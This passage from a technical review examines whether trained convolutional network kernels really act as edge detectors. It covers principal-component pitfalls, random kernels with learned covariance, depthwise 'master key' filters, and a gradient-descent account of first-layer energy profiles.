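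Frija-Altarac and Toews also tested whether networks could work with these three patterns alone. They removed the other six from every 3×3 kernel in the trained networks, and accuracy dropped sharply. After they trained the remaining coefficients for eight more passes through ImageNet, VGG16 recovered to 92% of its original accuracy and ResNet50 to 94%. The sharp drop means that the original networks did depend on the removed patterns, even though these held only 21% and 38% of their energy. The recovered networks had learned a different solution with simpler kernels.

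In a further experiment they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, allowing only some of the patterns. ResNet20 is a smaller relative of ResNet50.

| Patterns allowed in each kernel | VGG16 accuracy | ResNet20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| Constant and two gradients | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| Four patterns | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| Six patterns | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Eight patterns | 72.9% | 67.6% |
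| All nine | 73.0% | 68.1% |

Adding the two gradients doubled VGG16's accuracy, which is good evidence that kernels comparing one side with the other are valuable. But ResNet20 reached 63% of its full accuracy with only constant kernels. This may be because a ResNet adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so it can subtract a blurred map from an unblurred one. That difference is large near edges in any direction. If so, some of ResNet20's neurons may respond to edges even though none of its kernels is shaped like one.

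Patterns missing from individual kernels can also arise from combining layers, so a network with only simple kernels can still detect more complex patterns. For example, applying [-1, 0, 1] twice, without a ReLU in between, is equivalent to applying [1, 0, -2, 0, 1] once, which responds to lines but not to steady gradients.

### Smooth kernels produce gradients anyway

The comparison with 33% assumes that neighbouring weights are independent, but in trained kernels they are strongly correlated. Correlation alone raises the share of constant and gradient patterns, because these change least from one position to the next.

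Random kernels show how large this effect is. Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution in which the correlation between two weights depends only on their distance d in pixels. The table gives the share of the kernels' total energy that would then be in the constant and the two gradients.

| Correlation at distance d | Correlation between direct neighbours | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
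| None | 0 | 33% |
| exp(−d) | 0.37 | 59% |
| exp(−d²/2) | 0.61 | 77% |

These shares are close to the 62% of ResNet50 and the 79% of VGG16, even though the recipe includes no rule about edges. The middle row uses the same formula that Fortuin and colleagues used as their starting assumption about the weights of a ResNet, where it gave better classification than assuming independent weights.

Some of these random kernels would respond well to edges, because a smooth kernel with a positive side and a negative side is an edge kernel whether it was trained or generated at random. The energy share can't show whether training favoured edge detection or only smoothness, with edge kernels as a by-product.

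Principal components have the same weakness. In a layer where half the kernels have three rows of [0, 1, 2] and the other half have three rows of [2, 1, 0], every kernel computes a weighted average, because none has a negative weight. The mean kernel is all 1s, and each kernel differs from it by three rows of [-1, 0, 1] or the negative of that. Principal component analysis therefore returns a single component, a horizontal gradient, which explains 100% of the variance. Someone who looked only at this component would wrongly conclude that the layer is made up of edge detectors.

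This happens whenever the data consist of one smooth shape in slightly different positions. Neuroscientists have run into it with recordings of brain activity over time. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all have the same bell-shaped response z(t), each shifted by a small amount τ. For small shifts,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ · z′(t)

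so the responses differ mainly by multiples of the slope z′(t), which is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other. The analysis duly finds a component with that shape, although no neuron responds that way. For kernels, the equivalent would be a layer of blob detectors with slightly different centres.

With larger shifts, further wave-like components appear. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems with translational invariance* (Park, 2024) showed that when the statistics of a grid are the same at every position, its principal components correspond to the waves of Fourier analysis. This result does not apply exactly to a 3×3 kernel, which is too small, but it helps explain why the principal components of kernels look so much like the fixed cosine patterns.

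In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Maxwell Shinn's study of these "phantom oscillations". They point out that very different datasets can have the same principal components, so the components are poor evidence of where the data came from. For example, the leading components of small patches of photographs are also a constant and two gradients, though the patches are not edge detectors.

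#### Replacing learned kernels with random ones

If the covariance of the kernels (a table of how each pair of weights varies together) captured everything important about them, a network should work about as well with random kernels that have the same covariance. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) tested this in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* using ConvMixer, an image classifier that uses depthwise convolution. Depthwise convolution applies a separate kernel to each channel, and researchers have found that these kernels fall into recognisable clusters after training.

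They computed the covariance of the 9×9 kernels in each layer of a trained ConvMixer and drew new kernels from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. They put these kernels into an untrained network, and in one set of runs they froze them while training the other weights. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after ten passes through the training images.

| Starting kernels | Kernels frozen | Kernels trained |
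|---|---|---|
| Independent random weights | 47.4% | 54.5% |
| Random, with the learned covariance | 53.4% | 55.5% |
| Copied from the trained network | 54.4% | 55.1% |

The correlated random kernels closed 6.0 percentage points of the 7.0-point gap between independent random kernels and learned ones. A random draw keeps the smoothness of the learned kernels and the typical position of their large weights, but not their exact shapes. Either the exact shapes mattered little, or the rest of the network learned to compensate for their absence. Trockman and colleagues also gave a formula for the covariance that requires no trained network, and frozen kernels drawn using that formula reached about 52%.

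This supports using covariance to summarise what makes a set of kernels useful. But the results may not carry over to the 3×3 kernels of most networks. The formula worked poorly at that size, and Trockman and colleagues believe 3×3 kernels have a fundamentally different structure.

### Mean kernels and central weights

Averaging all the kernels in a layer gives another simple summary. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, computed the mean kernel of each layer in a range of networks. Individual neurons often favour a direction, but the mean kernels of the inner layers tended to look the same after rotation or reflection. They scored a kernel K by

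S(K) = 1 − (1/14) · Σ ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖

where K̂ is the kernel scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over the seven rotations and reflections T that map a square onto itself, leaving out the one that changes nothing. The double bars denote the ordinary distance between two grids of weights, which is at most 2 here. A perfectly symmetric kernel scores 1, and a Sobel kernel scores about 0.31.

The mean kernels were not symmetric before training. Their symmetry was consistently high in networks trained to classify objects and scenes, but it did not develop in a VGG-16 trained to count heads. Randomly flipping training images left to right made the mean kernels more symmetric, which makes sense because flipping makes left-facing and right-facing edges equally common. The first layer was less symmetric than later ones.

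We can infer little about single neurons from a symmetric mean. If a layer has equal numbers of Sobel kernels facing up, down, left and right, plus one weak constant kernel, the Sobel kernels cancel in the average and only the constant remains. The layer then scores a perfect 1, even though nearly all its kernels are edge kernels. A layer of only constant kernels would also score 1.

Central weights tend to be larger than outer ones. *Locality-Promoting Representation Learning* (Schneider, 2019) counted how often the central weight of a 3×3 kernel was larger than its left-hand neighbour in five ImageNet networks. If position made no difference, it would be larger 50% of the time.

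| Network | Lower layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| ResNet50 | 52.9% | 55.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| Xception | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| MobileNet | 80.5% | 58.8% |

Schneider reached the same overall conclusion with other versions of the comparison, including some that ignored the sign of the weights. The tendency is clear in the lower layers, especially in Xception and MobileNet, which rely on depthwise convolution. In the upper layers it is mostly weaker, and in InceptionV3 it reverses. He attributes this to upper layers working with coarser maps and more abstract features, for which exact location matters less.

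Large central weights show that kernels are mildly localised around their centres, but they are not evidence for edge detectors. A Sobel kernel has a central weight of zero, so a layer of Sobel kernels would show the opposite pattern. Kernels that detect spots or thin lines have large central weights, as does a kernel that passes its input through unchanged.

### Patterns that come from the architecture

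Some regularities in the weights have little to do with what neurons detect. In ResNet-18, Alsallakh and colleagues found sharp drops in symmetry at layers where the kernel moves two pixels at a time. The cause is the border of zeros that networks add around a map so that kernels can be applied at its edges. On a map with an even number of columns, a 3×3 kernel moving in steps of two starts on the zeros at the left but finishes on the last real column, so it never touches the zeros at the right. The same happens from top to bottom. Training adapts the kernels to this imbalance, and their average becomes lopsided.

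The lopsidedness largely disappears if the zeros affect all sides equally, as in a ResNet-50 trained on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224. Another remedy is partial convolution, which removes the influence of the zeros. Alsallakh and colleagues used it to retrain a network that labels every pixel of an image. After retraining, 93.6% of pixels kept the same label when an image was flipped, up from 91.4%. Someone who looked only at the original mean kernels could easily have mistaken an effect of the padding for a preference for certain edges.

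Weight banding looks even more like edge detection. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss, Schubert and colleagues found horizontal stripes in the final convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. They drew each neuron's weights after compressing its input channels into three colours. Within a neuron, the weights varied from top to bottom but hardly from left to right, as in a kernel for horizontal edges. The stripes were so uniform that the researchers first suspected a bug. But "no individual weight is unusual", they write, so a histogram of the weights would not have revealed the stripes.

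To find the cause, they built a simplified network with the same stripes and changed one thing at a time. Training it on images turned by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical. The pattern therefore depends on the images, in which up and down differ more consistently than left and right. For example, sky is usually above ground, but a dog may face either way.

Petrov and colleagues next removed global average pooling, an operation near the end of the network that replaces each channel with its average over all positions, and the stripes vanished. AlexNet, which has no such pooling, doesn't have them either. They propose that pooling discards the position of each feature, and that the network compensates by encoding relative height in the weights just before pooling. On this account, the striped kernels compare what is higher in the image with what is lower, using features already far removed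 from brightness.

The explanation is incomplete. Removing the pooling also eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. Averaging the simplified network's output only along rows, which preserves height, moved the stripes from the last layer to the one before it.

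## Edge-like kernels in the deeper layers of depthwise networks

In networks built on depthwise convolution, individual kernels have recognisable shapes at every depth, and some look like textbook edge filters. These shapes can be seen directly, whereas the stripes in InceptionV1's last layers became visible only after the researchers compressed each neuron's many input channels into three colours.

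### One kernel for each channel

An ordinary convolutional layer with 384 channels going in and 384 coming out has 147,456 kernels, one for each pair of channels. A depthwise-separable layer splits the work into two steps. First, a depthwise convolution applies one kernel K(j) to each input channel x(j). Then a pointwise convolution, which has 1×1 kernels, mixes the resulting maps:

y(i) = Σ W(i, j) · ( K(j) ∗ x(j) )

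The asterisk stands for sliding the kernel over the map, the sum runs over the input channels j, and each W(i, j) is a single number. With 384 channels, there are only 384 spatial kernels. Every neuron i has to use the same kernel K(j) on channel j and can change only the kernel's strength and sign.

Depthwise kernels may be easier to read because all the neurons in a layer share them. Suppose two input channels carry nearly the same map and a neuron needs the difference [-1, 0, 1]. In an ordinary layer, the neuron could use the kernels [2, -1, 0] and [-3, 1, 1], which add up to that pattern though neither looks like it. The next neuron could split its own pattern differently. In a depthwise layer, all the neurons use the same two kernels, so an odd split that works for one will rarely work for the rest.

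In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) compared random samples of kernels from all layers of ordinary and depthwise convolutional networks. Kernels from three depthwise networks, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt V2, had clear patterns even in the deepest layers, while those from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolution, seemed to have no structure. The comparison is a little unfair because ordinary kernels are mostly 3×3, while many of the depthwise ones are 5×5 or 7×7 and so have more room for a visible shape. Ordinary kernels also have regularities that aren't visible by eye, such as the uneven principal components that Gavrikov and Keuper measured.

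### Sorting a million kernels with one number

To go beyond visual impressions, Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million trained 5×5 kernels and more than a million trained 7×7 kernels. They left out each network's first layer, which is an ordinary convolution with Gabor-like filters. They subtracted each kernel's mean and scaled the result to length 1, so kernels that differed only in strength or by an added constant became identical.

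They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder reduced each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1, and the decoder rebuilt the kernel from that number. Using more numbers would have reproduced the kernels more accurately, but using only one let the researchers lay out everything the decoder could produce along a line. They decoded 500 evenly spaced values and named sections of the resulting strip of kernels by hand.

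To classify a real kernel, they found its closest match among 10,000 decoded ones. The kernel counted as classified if its dissimilarity to that match (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two) was below 0.3, or below 0.2 for 5×5 kernels.

Ten labels covered most of the strip:

- On-centre kernels have a positive middle and a negative surround, and off-centre kernels are the reverse. Both resemble a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell shape minus a wider one. They respond to spots and have no preferred orientation.
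- First derivatives are positive on one side and negative on the other, like a larger and smoother Sobel kernel. There are horizontal and vertical versions, each in both signs.
- Second derivatives have a central stripe with opposite flanks, which suits lines. They come in two signs and were the rarest group.
- Crosses have their large weights along the middle row and the middle column, again in two signs. Babaiee and colleagues do not know why they form.

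Only the first derivatives are edge kernels in the sense of the Sobel filter, and they were not the most common group. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, on-centre and off-centre kernels were the most common, followed by crosses, which became more frequent with depth and dominated the last layer. Crosses were much rarer in EfficientNet-B4.

Subtracting the mean could have made kernels that only compute a weighted average look like edge kernels, as it can in principal component analysis. But Babaiee and colleagues also added up the original weights in each group. The sums for the first derivatives clustered around zero, so most of these kernels do compare one side with the other.

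### How many kernels fit

The share of kernels that passed the threshold varied widely between networks. All those in the table have 7×7 kernels.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k | Trained on the larger ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 82.1% | 92.4% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95.2% | – |
| HorNet Tiny | 80.7% | – |
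| MogaNet Small | 78.9% | – |
| ConvMixer | 56.6% | – |

Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have more classifiable kernels. ConvMixer, the least accurate network in the table, fits this, as does the benefit of more training data. But among the ConvNeXt V2 models trained on ImageNet-1k, the share of classifiable kernels falls from 97% to 82% as the models grow larger and more accurate. A network's design seems to matter more than its accuracy.

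Some individual layers also departed from the pattern. Layer 14 of HorNet Tiny had few or no classifiable kernels, unlike the layers around it. Most networks with 5×5 kernels had one or two layers full of kernels with a solid square in one corner of the grid, and these squares reappeared when the researchers retrained EfficientNet-B4 from two different random initialisations. The autoencoder worked poorly on 3×3 kernels, but a different clustering method found similar on-centre and derivative shapes in MobileNetV3.

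The dissimilarity threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, so the matching pattern may account for only 49% of a classified kernel's energy. Even so, a kernel of 49 independent random weights would pass less than about once in a million tries, so the result is not an accident of noise. Smooth random kernels would pass far more often because they vary in fewer ways, and they would make a better baseline.

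The labels are also partly subjective. The paper lists eight main classes in one place and ten patterns in another, and someone else might have grouped the kernels differently. The clusters are not just a product of the autoencoder, though, because ConvNeXt kernels also form separate clusters when plotted along their first three principal components.

### The master key filters hypothesis

If unrelated networks end up with the same few kernel shapes, those shapes may not depend on the task. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues proposed in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025) that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that depthwise kernels tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

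Their main evidence comes from moving kernels between networks. They trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made objects in ImageNet, copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them, and trained everything else on the natural objects. In a 2014 experiment with the same split, Yosinski and colleagues had found that accuracy dropped as they copied more layers, and many researchers concluded that deep filters are specialised. Copying only the depthwise kernels caused no such drop, even when the kernels came from all the layers. However, the 2014 experiment copied whole filters, including the weights that mix channels, while the new network learned those weights from scratch.

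In a variation on this test, copying the kernels in the right order gave 86.9% accuracy, the same as ordinary training. Shuffling them randomly across layers gave 86.2%, and repeating the kernels of the first three layers throughout the network gave 86.9%. Evidently, the deeper layers' kernels don't have shapes that are useful only in their own layers.

However, some sources gave better kernels than others. A small ConvNeXt trained on the Oxford Pets photographs reached 52.4% accuracy with frozen kernels from a network trained on the same photographs. It reached 61.9% with kernels from a network trained on pictures of food, but only 45.2% with kernels from one trained on about 2,000 pictures of flowers. Larger datasets generally gave better kernels, even when their subject was unrelated. If there is a common set of kernel shapes, networks trained on little data do not fully learn it.

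#### From thousands of kernels to eight

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then looked for the smallest set that would do. They took 50 patterns from an autoencoder like the earlier one and replaced each of the 6,624 kernels in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its best approximation of the form

a · f + b

where f is one of the patterns, a sets its strength and sign, and b is a constant added to all 49 weights. They removed the patterns one at a time, always dropping the one whose loss did least harm. Accuracy hardly changed until about ten were left. The researchers then generated new variants around the ten best patterns and repeated the search, which ended with eight.

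The table shows ImageNet accuracy after the replacement, with no further training.

| Replacement patterns | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50, evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10, evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8, from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8, random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

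The eight patterns capture most of what the trained kernels do, although the losses of 3.5 to 6.3 points mean that the discarded details also mattered. The Huge model lost only 3.5 points, which is remarkable for a network with 49,632 kernels. The HorNet result is also strong evidence, because the search never used that network. Adding the constant b to every weight adds b times the sum of the values under the kernel, so each replacement is one of the eight shapes plus some uniform blur.

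Six of the eight patterns resemble first derivatives. Two of them compare broad areas, one from left to right and the other from top to bottom. The other four each compare the centre with the neighbour directly above, below, left or right of it. Some of the six are derivatives only loosely. In the first pattern, the weight just below the centre is 0.94 and the central weight is −0.23. The larger weight holds about 88% of the pattern's energy, so the pattern mainly shifts the map by one position. The last two patterns are a sharpening kernel, with a positive centre and a slightly negative surround, and a narrow Gaussian blob.

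### Replacing learned shapes with formulas

Scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to analyse images at different levels of blur, singles out the Gaussian and its derivatives as the natural filters for a first layer of vision. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, tested whether the same family describes the eight learned patterns. They started from a version of the Gaussian made for grids, T(m, n), where m and n are the horizontal and vertical positions, and built each model from it:

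- broad comparison from left to right: [T(m+1, n) − T(m−1, n)] / 2
- comparison with a direct neighbour: T(m+1, n) − T(m, n)
- sharpening: the unchanged input minus a multiple of the Laplacian of T, which measures how far a value lies from the average of its neighbours
- blob: T itself

The vertical versions swap m and n. The only parameters left to fit were the widths of the Gaussians and, for the sharpening kernel, a strength. In the best-performing fit, the widths were about 0.5 to 1.1 grid steps, so the Gaussians smooth very little.

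When Lindeberg and colleagues put these idealised kernels into a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny without further training, accuracy was 65.7%, about 11 points lower than with the eight learned patterns. The formulas therefore miss details that the trained network relied on. The gap almost vanished when they froze the kernels and trained the rest of the network for 300 passes through ImageNet. The figures are averages over three runs.

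| Depthwise kernels | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6,624 trainable kernels | 82.79% |
| Eight learned patterns, frozen | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised patterns, frozen | 82.54% |
| Eight idealised patterns, trainable widths | 82.61% |

In these networks, Lindeberg and colleagues gave each channel the idealised kernel closest to the one it had in a fully trained network, and took the other weights from a pretrained model. The experiment shows that eight shapes are enough once it is known which channels each should go in. The earlier shuffling result suggests that the exact placement matters little, but that test used thousands of kernels rather than eight.

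Matching each trained kernel to its closest idealised one also gives a count of how many are edge-like.

| Closest idealised kernel | Number of kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blob | 4,176 | 63% |
| Sharpening | 915 | 14% |
| Broad comparison, two directions | 859 | 13% |
| Comparison with a direct neighbour, four directions | 674 | 10% |

About 23% of the kernels in this network are closest to a derivative. Every kernel was assigned to one of the eight groups, even if it fit poorly. Because the matching allows an added constant, the blob group contains both kernels that blur and kernels with a negative surround.

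Of the broad comparisons, 705 are between above and below and only 154 are between left and right. This would make sense if up and down differ more consistently than left and right in photographs, which is also the likely reason for the horizontal stripes in weight banding.

### What a derivative kernel in layer 12 detects

A derivative kernel in a deep layer responds to changes across its input map, which need not match edges in the image. For example, if the input channel responds to woven cloth, the kernel responds strongly where a tablecloth ends, even if the table underneath has the same colour and brightness. It does not respond to the sharp edge of a shadow on the cloth.

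Kernels in the deeper layers also work at a larger scale. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny shrinks its maps several times, so by layer 12 a picture 224 pixels wide has become a map 14 positions wide. Each step in the map covers 16 pixels, and a 7×7 kernel spans half the width of the picture. That is too coarse to locate an outline, but it suits broad comparisons, such as whether there is more cloth on the left than on the right.

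The kernel is also only one part of a neuron. In ConvNeXt, a pointwise layer mixes the outputs of all the depthwise channels before the network applies its nonlinearity. A neuron at that point may combine a derivative of one map with a blurred copy of another, and its response need not resemble either.

Mixing could in principle produce edge detectors for every orientation, even though the eight patterns are aligned with the rows and columns of the grid. The derivative in any direction φ is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical ones:

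∂φ = cos φ · ∂x + sin φ · ∂y

Lindeberg and colleagues point out that the formula does not apply directly to single neurons, because each depthwise kernel acts on its own map. Adding the horizontal derivative of a cloth map to the vertical derivative of a fur map does not give a diagonal derivative of either map. The formula works only where two channels carry similar maps.

### Random kernels with learned mixing

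Trained depthwise kernels have regular shapes, but the network might do almost as well without those shapes. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze all spatial kernels at their random starting values and trained everything else, including the pointwise layers. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and several other networks that have a pointwise layer after each spatial one lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while networks without such layers lost at least 16. On ImageNet, the first group lost 3 to 8 points, and ResNet-18, which belongs to the second group, lost 35.

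A pointwise layer can build new kernels by combining the responses of random ones. For example, if the kernels [3, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 4] are applied to the same feature map, half the second response minus half the first equals the response of [-1, 0, 1], an edge kernel that does not appear in the weights. With enough random kernels, a network can build any kernel of the same size.

To test this, Gavrikov and Keuper inserted a pointwise layer after every spatial layer of a ResNet-18 variant and increased the number of random kernels available to it.

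| Network | Random kernels, frozen | Trainable kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| With mixing | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| With mixing, 8 times as many kernels | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| With mixing, 64 times as many kernels | 72.5% | 71.9% |

These ImageNet accuracies come from single runs, so the small differences in the last row mean little, but the rise in the middle column is large enough to trust. A network can classify images well even when none of its spatial kernels has learned anything.

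The same algebra weakens the conclusions we can draw from networks built on fixed edge kernels. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) describes a network with 16 fixed 3×3 edge kernels, whose weights each sum to zero. Only eight of the 16 are linearly independent, but eight are enough to build every 3×3 kernel that sums to zero. If a later layer can freely mix their responses to the same map, the network can form spot, line and checkerboard kernels as easily as edge kernels.

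Strictly depthwise networks have less freedom because they apply only one kernel to each feature map, and mixing cannot change that kernel's shape. Random kernels still work in these networks. MobileNet v2, which is depthwise, was among the networks that lost less than two points on CIFAR-10. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) found that ConvMixers with frozen random kernels performed only slightly worse than fully trained ones, while networks that learned only their spatial kernels and kept random mixing did far worse. Random kernels probably work because many channels carry overlapping information, so a neuron can combine differently filtered versions of the same feature from several of them.

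Some variety among the kernels is necessary. Cazenavette and colleagues rebuilt a ResNet with nine depthwise kernels per channel. Its accuracy fell when every channel received the same nine random kernels, and fell further when all the kernels were plain averages. The network failed when the kernels passed their input through unchanged, because it could no longer combine neighbouring positions.

These results are compatible with the 0.1% accuracy for eight random patterns because the two experiments tested different things. Babaiee and colleagues put the random patterns into a trained network, whose other weights had adapted to the learned kernels. Their test shows that trained kernels resemble the eight master patterns rather than eight arbitrary ones. Gavrikov and Keuper let the other weights adapt to the random kernels, so they tested whether a network needs trained kernels.

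The strongest evidence that learned shapes matter comes from large kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the disadvantage of random kernels grew with kernel size. Trained 9×9 kernels varied mainly near their centres, while mixtures of random ones varied equally everywhere and never became as sharp. In ConvMixer, as noted earlier, random kernels with the learned covariance recover most of the lost accuracy. Trockman and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 and for kernels larger than 3×3, the covariance from a 32-channel ConvMixer was a better starting point for a 256-channel ConvMixer than the covariance from another 256-channel network. This evidence suggests that training helps large kernels mostly by making them smooth and concentrating their weight near the centre, and that a precise derivative shape adds comparatively little.

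## Why training makes the first layer sensitive to edges

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found that common image classifiers developed edge-like filters even when trained on meaningless labels, and that classifiers without such filters were no less accurate. The usefulness of edges for recognising objects therefore cannot be the whole explanation for these filters.

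### The energy profile

Two networks rarely learn the same filters in the same order, so Chowers and Weiss compared whole layers. They began with the principal components of the image patches that the filters cover. In photographs, the leading components are coarse patterns, such as uniform brightness and gradual changes across the patch, and the last ones are fine patterns, such as checkerboards. The energy profile of a layer with K filters has one number for each component:

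e(i)² = (1/K) Σ ( w(k) · u(i) )²

Here u(i) is component i, w(k) · u(i) is the weighted sum that filter k gives when the patch is u(i), and the sum runs over all the filters. A large e(i) means that the layer as a whole is sensitive to component i. Chowers and Weiss compared two layers by calculating the correlation between their profiles. CelebA, in the last column, is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces.

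| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11, different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11, before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| VGG-11, true labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Before training, the profile is roughly flat. Trained layers respond weakly to the coarsest and finest patterns and most strongly to those in between. A layer of edge filters would have a similar profile. The Sobel kernel, for instance, outputs zero for both uniform brightness and a 3×3 checkerboard.

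The near-zero correlations in the fourth row also rule out lazy training in this layer. If the weights had barely moved, the small random bumps in the initial profile would have survived, and the correlation would be close to 1. The 0.80 correlation between VGG-11 and ResNet-18 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because any two smooth curves that peak near the middle correlate fairly well.

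### Random filters and random labels

To test whether networks need this profile, Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, accuracy on both training images and new images was almost the same as with a trained first layer, evidently because the later layers learned to compensate.

Yosinski and colleagues, by contrast, had found that frozen random filters did clearly worse on ImageNet. The size of the filters may explain the difference. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values and VGG-11 has 64 first-layer filters, so even random filters keep nearly all the information in the patch. Yosinski and colleagues used a network modelled on AlexNet, whose 96 first-layer filters each cover 363 values. When those filters are random, they discard most of the possible patterns, and no later layer can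 recover them.

To test the other prediction, Chowers and Weiss gave every training image a random label, so the network could only memorise which label went with which image. The first layer still developed nearly the same profile (last row of the table), so the profile can't depend on what distinguishes a cat from a truck. However, this result concerns only the layer's overall sensitivity, and a layer can have this profile without containing a single clean Gabor filter.

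Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, had already proved part of this with a symmetry argument. Assume that the patches are normally distributed around zero, that the labels are random, and that the starting weights favour no direction. Reversing the sign of component i in every patch and in the starting weights gives an equally likely dataset and equally likely starting weights, so trained filters with component i reversed are as likely as the originals. The reversal flips the sign of the product of a filter's strengths along components i and j, so that product averages to zero. The filters therefore have the same principal components as the patches, whatever the architecture or learning rate.

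Maennel and colleagues observed the same alignment with real images and real labels. They attribute this to small patches being nearly independent of the label, since a 3×3 patch of blue could come from a ship, a bird or a car. Their proof does not determine how strongly the filters respond to each component. In their experiments, the strength of the response first rose with the component's size in the images and then fell.

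### How gradient descent produces the profile

Chowers and Weiss derived a formula for this curve in a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters and no ReLU, and its output is the sum of the filters' average responses over the image. Since everything is linear, the output depends only on the average filter w̄ and on each image's average patch. With squared error and step size η, and leaving out constant factors, each training step changes the average filter by

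w̄(t) = w̄(t−1) − η · [ A w̄(t−1) − b ]

where A is the covariance matrix of the patches and b is the average, over all images, of the image's average patch multiplied by its label.

Let λ(i) be the typical size of component i in the patches, calculated like e(i) but with patches in place of filters. Along this component, A simply multiplies by λ(i)². If m(t) is the strength of component i in the average filter, then

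m(t) = (1 − ηλ²) · m(t−1) + η · b(i)

Starting from zero, the steps add up to a geometric series, whose sum is

m(t) = b(i) · [ 1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ ] / λ²

If labels have nothing to do with patches, b(i) should be zero. But in any finite dataset some correlation remains by chance, and its typical size is proportional to λ(i), because a component that varies more gives larger chance correlations. One factor of λ therefore cancels:

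e(i) ∝ [ 1 − (1 − ηλ(i)²)ᵗ ] / λ(i)

The published version has an extra factor of η², which doesn't affect the shape because it is the same for every component. The profile depends only on the size of the components, the step size and the number of steps.

The table applies the formula to a coarse component with λ = 2 and a fine one with λ = 0.2, using a step size of 0.1.

| Component | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | Limit |
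|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, λ = 2 | (1 − 0.6¹⁰) / 2 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fine, λ = 0.2 | (1 − 0.996¹⁰) / 0.2 = 0.20 | 4.91 | 5.00 |

The layer is two and a half times as sensitive to the coarse pattern as to the fine one after ten steps, but almost ten times as sensitive to the fine one after 1,000 steps. The coarse pattern produces large gradients, so the filters finish learning it within the first ten steps. The fine pattern produces small gradients, but its weight has to become much larger to have the same effect on the output. At any step, the layer is most sensitive to the component with λ of about 1.1/√(ηt), which is 1.1 after 10 steps and 0.11 after 1,000. Since real training stops after a finite number of steps, sensitivity peaks at an intermediate λ.

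Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with real networks, choosing the number of steps that gave the best fit, so the comparison tests the shape of the curve but not its timing. The correlation was 0.90 for models trained on ImageNet, 0.94 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with 0.1 for random initial weights.

Two interventions provide better evidence. The first made the labels depend on the patches by sorting the CIFAR-10 images according to how much of a chosen component they contained and dividing them into ten equal classes. The correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels dropped to around zero. The second amplified one component in every patch but kept the original labels. The profile changed as the formula predicted for the new value of λ.

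The derivation still differs from a real network in two ways. It assumes that patches from the same image are uncorrelated, which is false for neighbouring patches in a photograph. Every filter in the linear network also receives the same gradient, so each one ends up as its own random starting weights plus the same learned pattern, but a real first layer learns many different patterns. The formula describes the overall sensitivity of real first layers well, but the derivation may not fully explain why.

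### Whitening

As the number of steps grows, e(i) approaches a constant divided by λ(i). The strength of component i in the layer's output is e(i) times λ(i), so all components approach equal strength. This is called whitening, because white noise also contains all frequencies equally. In the example above, the output strengths are 0.99 and 0.04 after ten steps, and 1.00 and 0.98 after 1,000 steps.

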